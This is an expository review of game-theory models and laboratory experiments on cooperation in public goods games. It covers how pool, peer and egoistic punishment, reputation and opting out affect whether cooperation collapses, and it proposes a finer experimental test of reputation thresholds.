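Police and courts have to be paid for even when nobody breaks the rules. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) models this with punishers who pay a fixed amount into a punishment pool in each of their groups. A defector pays a fine if the group contains at least one punisher. Unlike peer punishers, pool punishers always earn less than ordinary cooperators in the same group, so ordinary cooperators can invade them even when no defectors remain.

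The three strategies can then replace one another in a cycle. Punishers drive out defectors, ordinary cooperators drive out punishers, and defectors drive out ordinary cooperators. At r = 2 and a very low cost of 0.01, as the fine rose, punishers first coexisted with defectors, then took over the whole grid, and finally coexisted with both other strategies. All these transitions were continuous.

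At higher costs, fines can replace one sudden transition with another. When the cost was above about 0.21, defectors and punishers could no longer coexist by themselves, and the population switched abruptly from all defectors to all punishers as the fine rose. At r = 3.8, it switched abruptly from a mixture of defectors and ordinary cooperators to a mixture of defectors and punishers.

When defectors, ordinary cooperators and punishers coexist, a larger fine can reduce the number of punishers. The fine weakens defectors, who had been limiting the spread of ordinary cooperators, and the additional cooperators then displace punishers.

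Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc also found that small grids could give the wrong result. One random start on a 390 × 390 grid ended with only punishers. When the researchers instead started with blocks of each strategy, all three coexisted, and this mixture then invaded the population of punishers. They needed grids more than 1,500 players wide to reach the mixture reliably from a random start. Zhang and colleagues used a grid 60 players wide. Their model has only two strategies, so this three-strategy cycle cannot occur, but a strategy is more likely to die out by chance on a grid that small.

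### Letting punishers keep the fine

Punishing is more attractive if the punisher gains from it. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes punishers who recover part of what each defector gained from their contributions. It compares the peer version of this punishment to bounty hunting.

Punishers need a much smaller critical mass to spread if they keep the fines they collect. Suppose that r = 3.5 and each punisher spends 0.1 to fine each defector 0.14. In a well-mixed population of only punishers and defectors, punishers must make up at least 73 per cent to spread if the fines disappear, but only 35 per cent if they keep them.

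In a well-mixed population, Juan Li and colleagues found that peer punishers of this kind could abruptly replace defectors as the fine rose or the cost fell. On a grid with r = 3.5, punishers and defectors could coexist if the cost was below about 0.3. At higher costs, punishers replaced defectors directly.

When punishers instead paid for a shared institution in advance, the familiar cycle returned. Raising the fine then mostly changed how many cooperators were punishers. It had little effect on the total number of cooperators, which depended more on the cost.

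Egoistic punishers, who kept the money, generally sustained cooperation at lower fines and higher costs than altruistic punishers, who did not. The main exception was peer punishment at r = 2, where defectors lost only two-fifths as much to an egoistic punisher as to an altruistic one because the amount a punisher could recover depended on r. The researchers suggest that fishing bans could work this way, with a fisher who catches someone breaking the ban receiving part of the illegal catch. Their model doesn't let punishers fine innocent people, though real bounty hunters might be tempted to.

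### A reputation for punishing

Reputation can also solve the problem of who punishes, if people learn who is likely to retaliate. De Silva and Sigmund (2010), in *Public Good Games with Incentives*, studied pairs of players who first decide whether to help each other and then whether to fine a partner who refused. In their model, a player's reputation shows whether they punish, and fitness depends only on payoff.

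Without reputation, punishment eventually fails. When everyone helps, punishers never have to act, so they earn the same as helpers who wouldn't punish, and the share of punishers can drift down by chance. If helping costs 1 and the fine is 2, defectors can invade once fewer than half the players are punishers. In the long run, the population neither helps nor punishes.

If helpers sometimes find out that a partner never punishes and take advantage by refusing to help, players who don't punish receive less help, so punishers do better. Even a very small chance of being found out makes the population bistable. It ends either with everyone helping and punishing or with everyone doing neither, depending on where it starts.

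There is a gap in this argument, which De Silva and Sigmund point out themselves. If everybody helps, nobody has a chance to reveal whether they punish. The researchers therefore added occasional mistakes, in which someone who meant to help fails to do so. A partner who lets this pass gains a reputation for leniency. Punishing is then worthwhile in a population of helpers if it costs less than

s(1 − e)b / [1 − s(1 − e)]

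where b is the benefit of being helped, s is the chance of another round and e is the chance of a mistake. With b = 3 and mistakes in 5 per cent of rounds, the limit is 0.7 at s = 0.2, 2.7 at s = 0.5 and 9.5 at s = 0.8. Rarer mistakes hardly change the limit, because they give punishers fewer bills to pay as well as fewer chances to prove themselves.

The mechanism depends on some selfishness among cooperators. If they always helped people they knew to be lenient, no one would have a reason to punish.

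### Reputation as a cheaper substitute

Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003), in *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*, combined the two mechanisms in groups of three. They found that playing with neighbours promotes cooperation, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, punishment and reputation also helped, and the presence of individuals who were less cooperative could make a population more cooperative.

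Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) later separated the contributions of punishment and reputation in *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*. They simulated 1,000 players who could contribute, free-ride or stay out for a small fixed income. Players could also punish anyone by paying 1 to take 2 from the target, so defectors could punish cooperators. Players could base their choice on the average reputation of the rest of their group, much as Zhang and colleagues' institution does, but they usually responded to a bad average by leaving the game.

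Without punishment or reputation, players contributed about 20 per cent of the time. Punishment alone lowered the rate, because players used it against cooperators as well as defectors. Reputation alone raised the rate to about 40 per cent, but only when defectors had a worse reputation than players who stayed out. When this reputation ranking was combined with punishment, contributing became the most common choice.

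Few players in this cooperative population punished anyone. Punishers appeared through random changes of strategy and soon became ordinary conditional cooperators, but cooperation was lower when such changes were rarer. Reputation was the main deterrent to defection, and a small supply of punishers supported it.

The ranking of bad behaviour mattered even when players could punish. Cooperation failed when players who opted out had a worse reputation than defectors. It succeeded under the other rankings, but when defecting did less damage to reputation, players punished more to compensate and earned less on average.

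Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, combined the mechanisms in a single strategy. Players who use it pass on help after receiving it, and otherwise help people with good reputations and punish those with bad ones. If they don't punish, these players can coexist with defectors, making up (b − 2c)/(b − c) of the population, where b is the benefit of help and c its cost. This is 50 per cent when b is three times c and 75 per cent when it is five times c.

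Punishment raises the share of these players, but it also introduces a critical mass below which they cannot spread. If helping is valuable enough and punishing is efficient enough, the average payoff also rises, even after subtracting fines and the cost of imposing them. Because some defectors remain, people who help everyone also help defectors, which gives these helpers a bad reputation and exposes them to punishment. This prevents them from replacing the punishers.

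This mixture can survive when keeping track of reputations slightly lowers a player's payoff. A simpler strategy that punishes and rewards by reputation but doesn't pass help on can't survive this loss, because unconditional helpers avoid it and take over. Sasaki and Uchida assume that everyone knows everyone's reputation and that nobody makes mistakes, so the result might not hold if people privately disagree about who deserves punishment.

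### Moving the threshold, removing it or softening the fall

The kinds of punishment can be compared by asking when the first defectors succeed in a cooperating population, and when rare cooperators succeed among defectors. The following values are for a well-mixed population with r = 2.5 and a full reputation gap of 1:

| Punishment | Defectors can invade when w is above | Rare cooperators can spread when w is below | Result as w rises |
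|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.286 | Jump |
| Free fine of 0.2 in every group | 0.4 | 0.4 | Jump at a higher w |
| Free fine of 0.6 in every group | Never | Any value | No collapse |
| Free fine of 0.2 below a reputation threshold | 0.286 | 0.4 | Gradual decline to zero |
| Free fine of 0.6 below a reputation threshold | 0.286 | Any value | Gradual decline to a lasting mixture |
| Fine of 0.3 from each cooperator, who pays 0.1 | Never | 0.18 | Established cooperation survives, but a large shock can destroy it |

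A small universal fine moves the threshold at which cooperation collapses, as giving reputable players a better game does in Yue and colleagues' model, while a large fine removes it. Reputation thresholds soften the collapse, but some defectors appear earlier than they would under a universal fine. With a fine of 0.6 and a reputation threshold of R0 = 12, about 39 per cent of players would still cooperate at w = 1, where reputation affects only the fine and not who gets copied.

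Costly punishment by cooperators protects those who already cooperate but does little to restore cooperation once a community has lost it. In the last row, w would have to fall below 0.18 before a few cooperators could restore it. The protection also lasts only while cooperators keep punishing, and in a well-mixed population second-order free-riders would gradually weaken it.

Letting people opt out can remove the need for a critical mass of cooperators. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, considered institutional penalties large enough to make both cooperation and defection stable when participation was compulsory. When people could opt out, the same penalties eventually led to cooperation. Once most people defect, people do better by staying out than by taking part, and once most have stayed out, cooperators have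 a chance to spread again.

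## What people do when reputation stops counting

Researchers can't set the payoff weight w in people as a programmer can in a simulation, but they can vary how much players benefit from a good reputation and measure the effect on contributions.

### When no more help will follow

In one experiment, the players' good names suddenly lost their use. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, describe this experiment, which they had published in 2002, and extend it. It involved 114 first-year students in 19 groups of six, who played anonymously under made-up names. There were two kinds of round:

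- In a public goods round, each player could pay DM 2.50 (German marks) into a pool. The researchers doubled the pool and shared it equally among all six players.
- In a helping round, each player could give up DM 2.50 so that another player gained DM 4. The recipient could never return the favour directly, but everyone could see how the recipient had behaved in both games.

A contributor got back only DM 0.83 of each DM 2.50, so the free-riding gain was DM 1.67 per round.

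Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds, then eight helping rounds. All 19 groups finished with four more public goods rounds. Before these final rounds, the researchers told about half of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow.

Contributions fell steadily when the first eight public goods rounds came in a block, but did not fall significantly when those rounds alternated with helping rounds. In the last four rounds, all the groups played the same game, but contributions declined only in those that had heard the announcement.

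The researchers write in their summary that contributions dropped quickly to zero, but the vertical axis of their graph starts at 35 per cent. Average contributions therefore seem to have stayed well above zero during those four rounds.

Players who refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the next round. Losing that help cost them DM 4, so free-riding lost them money on average if it raised the chance of a refusal by more than about 42 percentage points (1.67/4). The break-even point would be lower if free-riding also made later helpers more likely to refuse them.

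The result fits the view that reputation matters because it affects how others treat you. It can't show how sharply cooperation collapses as reputation loses value, because the announcement removed the prospect of help in one step. The comparison is also small, with five groups compared with five after the alternating rounds, and five with four after the blocks.

### A name that carries over and a name that doesn't

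People might have cooperated simply because alternating between two games gave them too much to keep track of. If so, the announcement could have lowered contributions by simplifying the game. Semmann and colleagues tested this with 120 students in 20 groups of six, giving each student two made-up names. Everyone used the first name in the helping rounds. Potential helpers could later see what a player had done in a public goods round under the first name, but not under the second.

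After ten introductory rounds, all groups played 15 public goods rounds. Ten groups used the name that carried over for ten rounds and then the other name for five, and the remaining groups did the reverse. The average shares of players who contributed were:

| Order | Name that carries over | Name that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Carried-over name first | 63.0% | 43.7% |
| Carried-over name second | 66.0% | 48.2% |

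None of these 15 rounds was a helping round, but the players didn't know how many rounds were left or which kind would come next. The chance of being helped later was enough to raise contributions by 18 or 19 percentage points.

This experiment also helps separate two of the accounts. Players could recognise one another in the public goods game under either name, so a generous player could earn the group's respect with both. The choice of name still made a clear difference. It should have made little difference if people copied those with good records regardless of how anyone treated them, so the result suggests that much of the value of a good reputation came from the help it could bring.

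More than 40 per cent of players still contributed under the name that could not bring them help. Semmann and colleagues suggest that playing the two games together may itself have raised cooperation.

Contributions also rose again when the useful name came second. The order of the names made little difference to how much people cooperated under each one, so the experiment showed no sign of strong hysteresis. But cooperation never came close to zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group could recover from near-universal defection.

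People may also value a person's good name for more than the help that person gives other players. In a related experiment, the researchers planted one player in each of 12 groups of seven. Six of the planted players gave to UNICEF and six did not, but both kinds were equally generous to other players. The other players refused to help the donors 30 per cent of the time and the non-donors 52 per cent.

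Planted donors got back only about DM 0.33 in help for each mark they gave to UNICEF, but they received eight votes to the non-donors' three in a secret ballot for a students' council. A public donation can therefore raise a donor's standing even when the donor loses money, and the reputation term in weighted fitness might represent this kind of reward.

### How contributions fall without reputation

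When players have no reputation to protect, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which people at first contributed between 40 and 60 per cent of their money on average. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, for a total of 1.6. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, and others changed members at random every round. Players could not track what any one person had done in earlier rounds, so nobody could build an individual reputation.

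Average contributions fell to 1.9 tokens by the final round in the changing groups and to 3.2 in the fixed ones. As in the simulations, a smooth average could hide sudden collapses in individual groups. Fehr and Gächter's longer 1999 version of the paper gives only the average and final contributions for each of the ten fixed groups.

These figures still allow a rough test. If contributions fall by the same amount every round, their average is halfway between the first and last values. The last column shows where each group would have had to start for its decline to be a straight line:

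| Group | Average over ten rounds | Final round | Starting level for a straight-line decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| 7 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Nobody could contribute more than 20 tokens, so group 2's contributions cannot have declined in a straight line. They must have stayed high for a while and then fallen faster, perhaps only near the end. Contributions in the other nine groups could have fallen steadily or suddenly, since either pattern could produce the same figures. Only group 9 reached zero, so complete collapse was rare within ten rounds.

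Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found a similar decline in all six sessions of an experiment with 140 students. They reshuffled the groups every round.

### Why contributions fall when most people aren't selfish

Fischbacher and Gächter also asked each participant how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members. The answers affected participants' earnings, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. About 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23 per cent gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Of the rest, 12 per cent gave more as others did, but only up to a point, and 10 per cent fitted none of these patterns.

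Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. On average, the answers followed the rule

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If everyone follows this rule and expects others to give what they gave in the last round, contributions fall from 8 tokens, the actual starting average, to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and level off at about 1.7. This happens even though nobody in the example is a pure free-rider, because each person gives less than they expect others to give, and everyone then lowers their expectations.

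The real decline was slower because people changed their expectations gradually. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players with the measured preferences and a realistic way of forming expectations, the simulated decline closely matched the actual one. When every simulated player gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed near 8 tokens. Giving every simulated player the same average preferences made little difference, except towards the end.

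Contributions fall further here because people give less when others give less, unlike in a model with a fixed reward for reputation. But there is no critical mass above which cooperation sustains itself. If others raise their contributions by 1 token, the average person adds only 0.425, so contributions drift towards the same low level from any starting point. There could be two stable levels only if, over part of the range, people added more than 1 token for each token others added.

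Of the 140 participants, 13 matched others exactly and 32 gave nothing, so fixed groups could still behave differently depending on who is in them. That would fit the critical mass reported from the Honduran villages.

### What punishment adds

Fehr and Gächter also had every participant play ten rounds in which they could punish the other members of their group. After seeing what each member had contributed, a player could assign up to ten points to any of them. Each point reduced the target's income for that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

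| Groups | Without punishment: all rounds | Without punishment: final round | With punishment: all rounds | With punishment: final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

With punishment, eight of the ten fixed groups ended with average contributions above 19 tokens. The other two ended at 13.5 and 10.5. The reported average and spread for the lowest group imply that two members gave all 20 tokens while the other two gave 2 tokens between them, so punishment did not stop free-riding in every group.

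Players punished large shortfalls most heavily. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two-thirds of their income for the round.

People also punished when they had nothing to gain from it. In another experiment, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gaechter, 2003) found that cooperation flourished when players could punish each other and broke down when they could not. The paper attributes the punishment to anger and other negative feelings towards defectors. Sigmund explains in *Punish or perish?* that the groups changed every round and no two players met twice, so if a defector behaved better after being punished, only strangers to the punisher benefited. Sigmund adds that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because players lost money both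 when they were fined and when they punished others.

Reputation can reduce this waste. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) reports an experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski with students in Erfurt. Eight people played 20 rounds of a public goods game and chose between two groups before each round. Players could build a reputation in both groups, but only one group allowed punishment. In a comparison experiment without reputation, players chose between a group with punishment and one without.

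In both experiments, about 70 per cent of players at first chose the group without punishment. When reputation was available, more and more players moved to the group that combined it with punishment. They punished about two-thirds less than players who had punishment alone, but they punished the worst free-riders more heavily. Contributions were highest in this group. Because players chose their groups, some of the difference may come from the kind of people each group attracted.

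The finding is close to what Podder, Righi and Pancotto saw in their simulations. Some people also punish cooperators, as the simulated players did.

*Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some groups, people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. This sometimes cancelled the benefit of punishment altogether. The paper links this behaviour partly to weak norms of civic cooperation.

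According to *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly began to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many students paid to penalise people more generous than themselves. Fehr and Gächter's students were also from Zurich, so their results may overstate what punishment achieves elsewhere. Models in which only defectors are fined leave out the punishment of generous people.

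### Whether people copy higher earners

In the simulations based on imitation, players tend to copy higher earners when only payoff counts, but the experiments suggest that people often decide in other ways.

Copying higher earners doesn't seem to drive the decline in contributions. Contributions fell in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment even though players saw only their group's total and so couldn't compare individual earnings. Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions without punishment in which players saw what each member of their group had given, so they could work out that those who gave least had earned most. If copying had driven the decline, this information should have made it faster, but contributions were the same as in the main sessions.

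People also change their behaviour before they have anyone to copy. Six of Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups played ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it. All six contributed more in the first round with punishment than in the first round of the experiment. Nobody had yet earned anything under the new rules, so the players must have expected punishment. Fischbacher and Gächter also point to an earlier experiment by the economist James Andreoni, in which cooperation recovered after the game restarted, whereas copying alone would have kept contributions low.

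In the 2002 experiment with helping rounds, the screen showed everyone's contribution and gain after each public goods round, and free-riders gained DM 2.50 more than contributors. Contributions still held up while helping rounds were possible. Contributors may have earned more overall because they received more help, so copying higher earners could explain this. Copying can't easily explain the effect of the announcement, which changed what players expected but not what they had earned.

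A defender of weighted fitness could say that the announcement raised w, the weight on payoff, to 1, so people began copying by payoff alone. But people would then be choosing w based on how much a good reputation could still help them, which is close to the view that reputation matters because it affects how others treat you.

Better evidence that people respond to payoffs comes from games they can refuse to join. In an experiment with 280 students, also by Semmann and colleagues, six players from a group of 14 chose in each round between joining a public goods game and taking a fixed €1.25. Those who joined could then contribute €1.25 or nothing, and the researchers multiplied the contributions by 3.6. Semmann and colleagues describe a cycle in the most common choice. Defectors spread when many people cooperated, people dropped out when defectors were common, and cooperation returned once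 few were taking part.

Players moved towards whichever choice paid best at each stage. They may have copied successful players or worked out the best choice themselves. In any one game, a defector always earned €1.25 more than a cooperator, so players who only copied the top earner would have turned to cooperation only after rounds without defectors. In groups of two or three, however, each euro contributed returned €1.80 or €1.20, respectively, to the contributor, so players who thought about the game had a good reason to cooperate when few others had joined.

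These experiments lasted 57 rounds at most, and the players were mainly students who had just learned the rules. Copying may matter more over years, as people take up the habits of those around them. None of the experiments placed players on a grid, so they don't test whether clusters of neighbours protect cooperation.

### Too few steps to find a threshold

None of these experiments varied the weight of payoff against reputation finely enough to find a threshold. The 2002 experiment compared groups that could expect more helping rounds with groups that could not, and its successor compared players' choices under two names. Rockenbach and Milinski compared games with and without reputation. Each comparison has only two settings, so it can show that reputation matters but not whether contributions fall gradually or suddenly in between.

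A finer version would be fairly easy to design. After each public goods round, a helping round could follow with probability p, which the researchers would announce in advance and vary from 0 to 1. Let d be the amount by which free-riding raises the chance of being refused help. With the payments used in 2002, contributing costs DM 1.67 and brings an expected DM 4pd in help, so it pays when p is above 0.417/d. If each refusal to contribute affects only the next helping round, the thresholds are:

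| Increase in the chance of being refused help, d | Contributing pays when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 |

Players who cared only about money should change their behaviour near these values. Conditional cooperators could make the change more gradual, or more abrupt if they reacted strongly to one another. Testing 11 values of p with ten groups of six at each would take 660 people, nearly six times as many as in the 2002 experiment.

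Even then, experiments with groups of six could not settle whether cooperation falls continuously or jumps to a lower level. One player is 17 per cent of such a group, so researchers could not observe the small remaining shares of cooperators that distinguish a steep decline from a jump. Results for individual groups could still show whether they split into high and low contributors near the threshold, as expected if cooperation depends on a critical mass.

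The same design could also test higher stakes. Doubling every payment would not change the thresholds in the table if helpers responded as before, so a fall in contributions would suggest that people also value a good reputation for its own sake.
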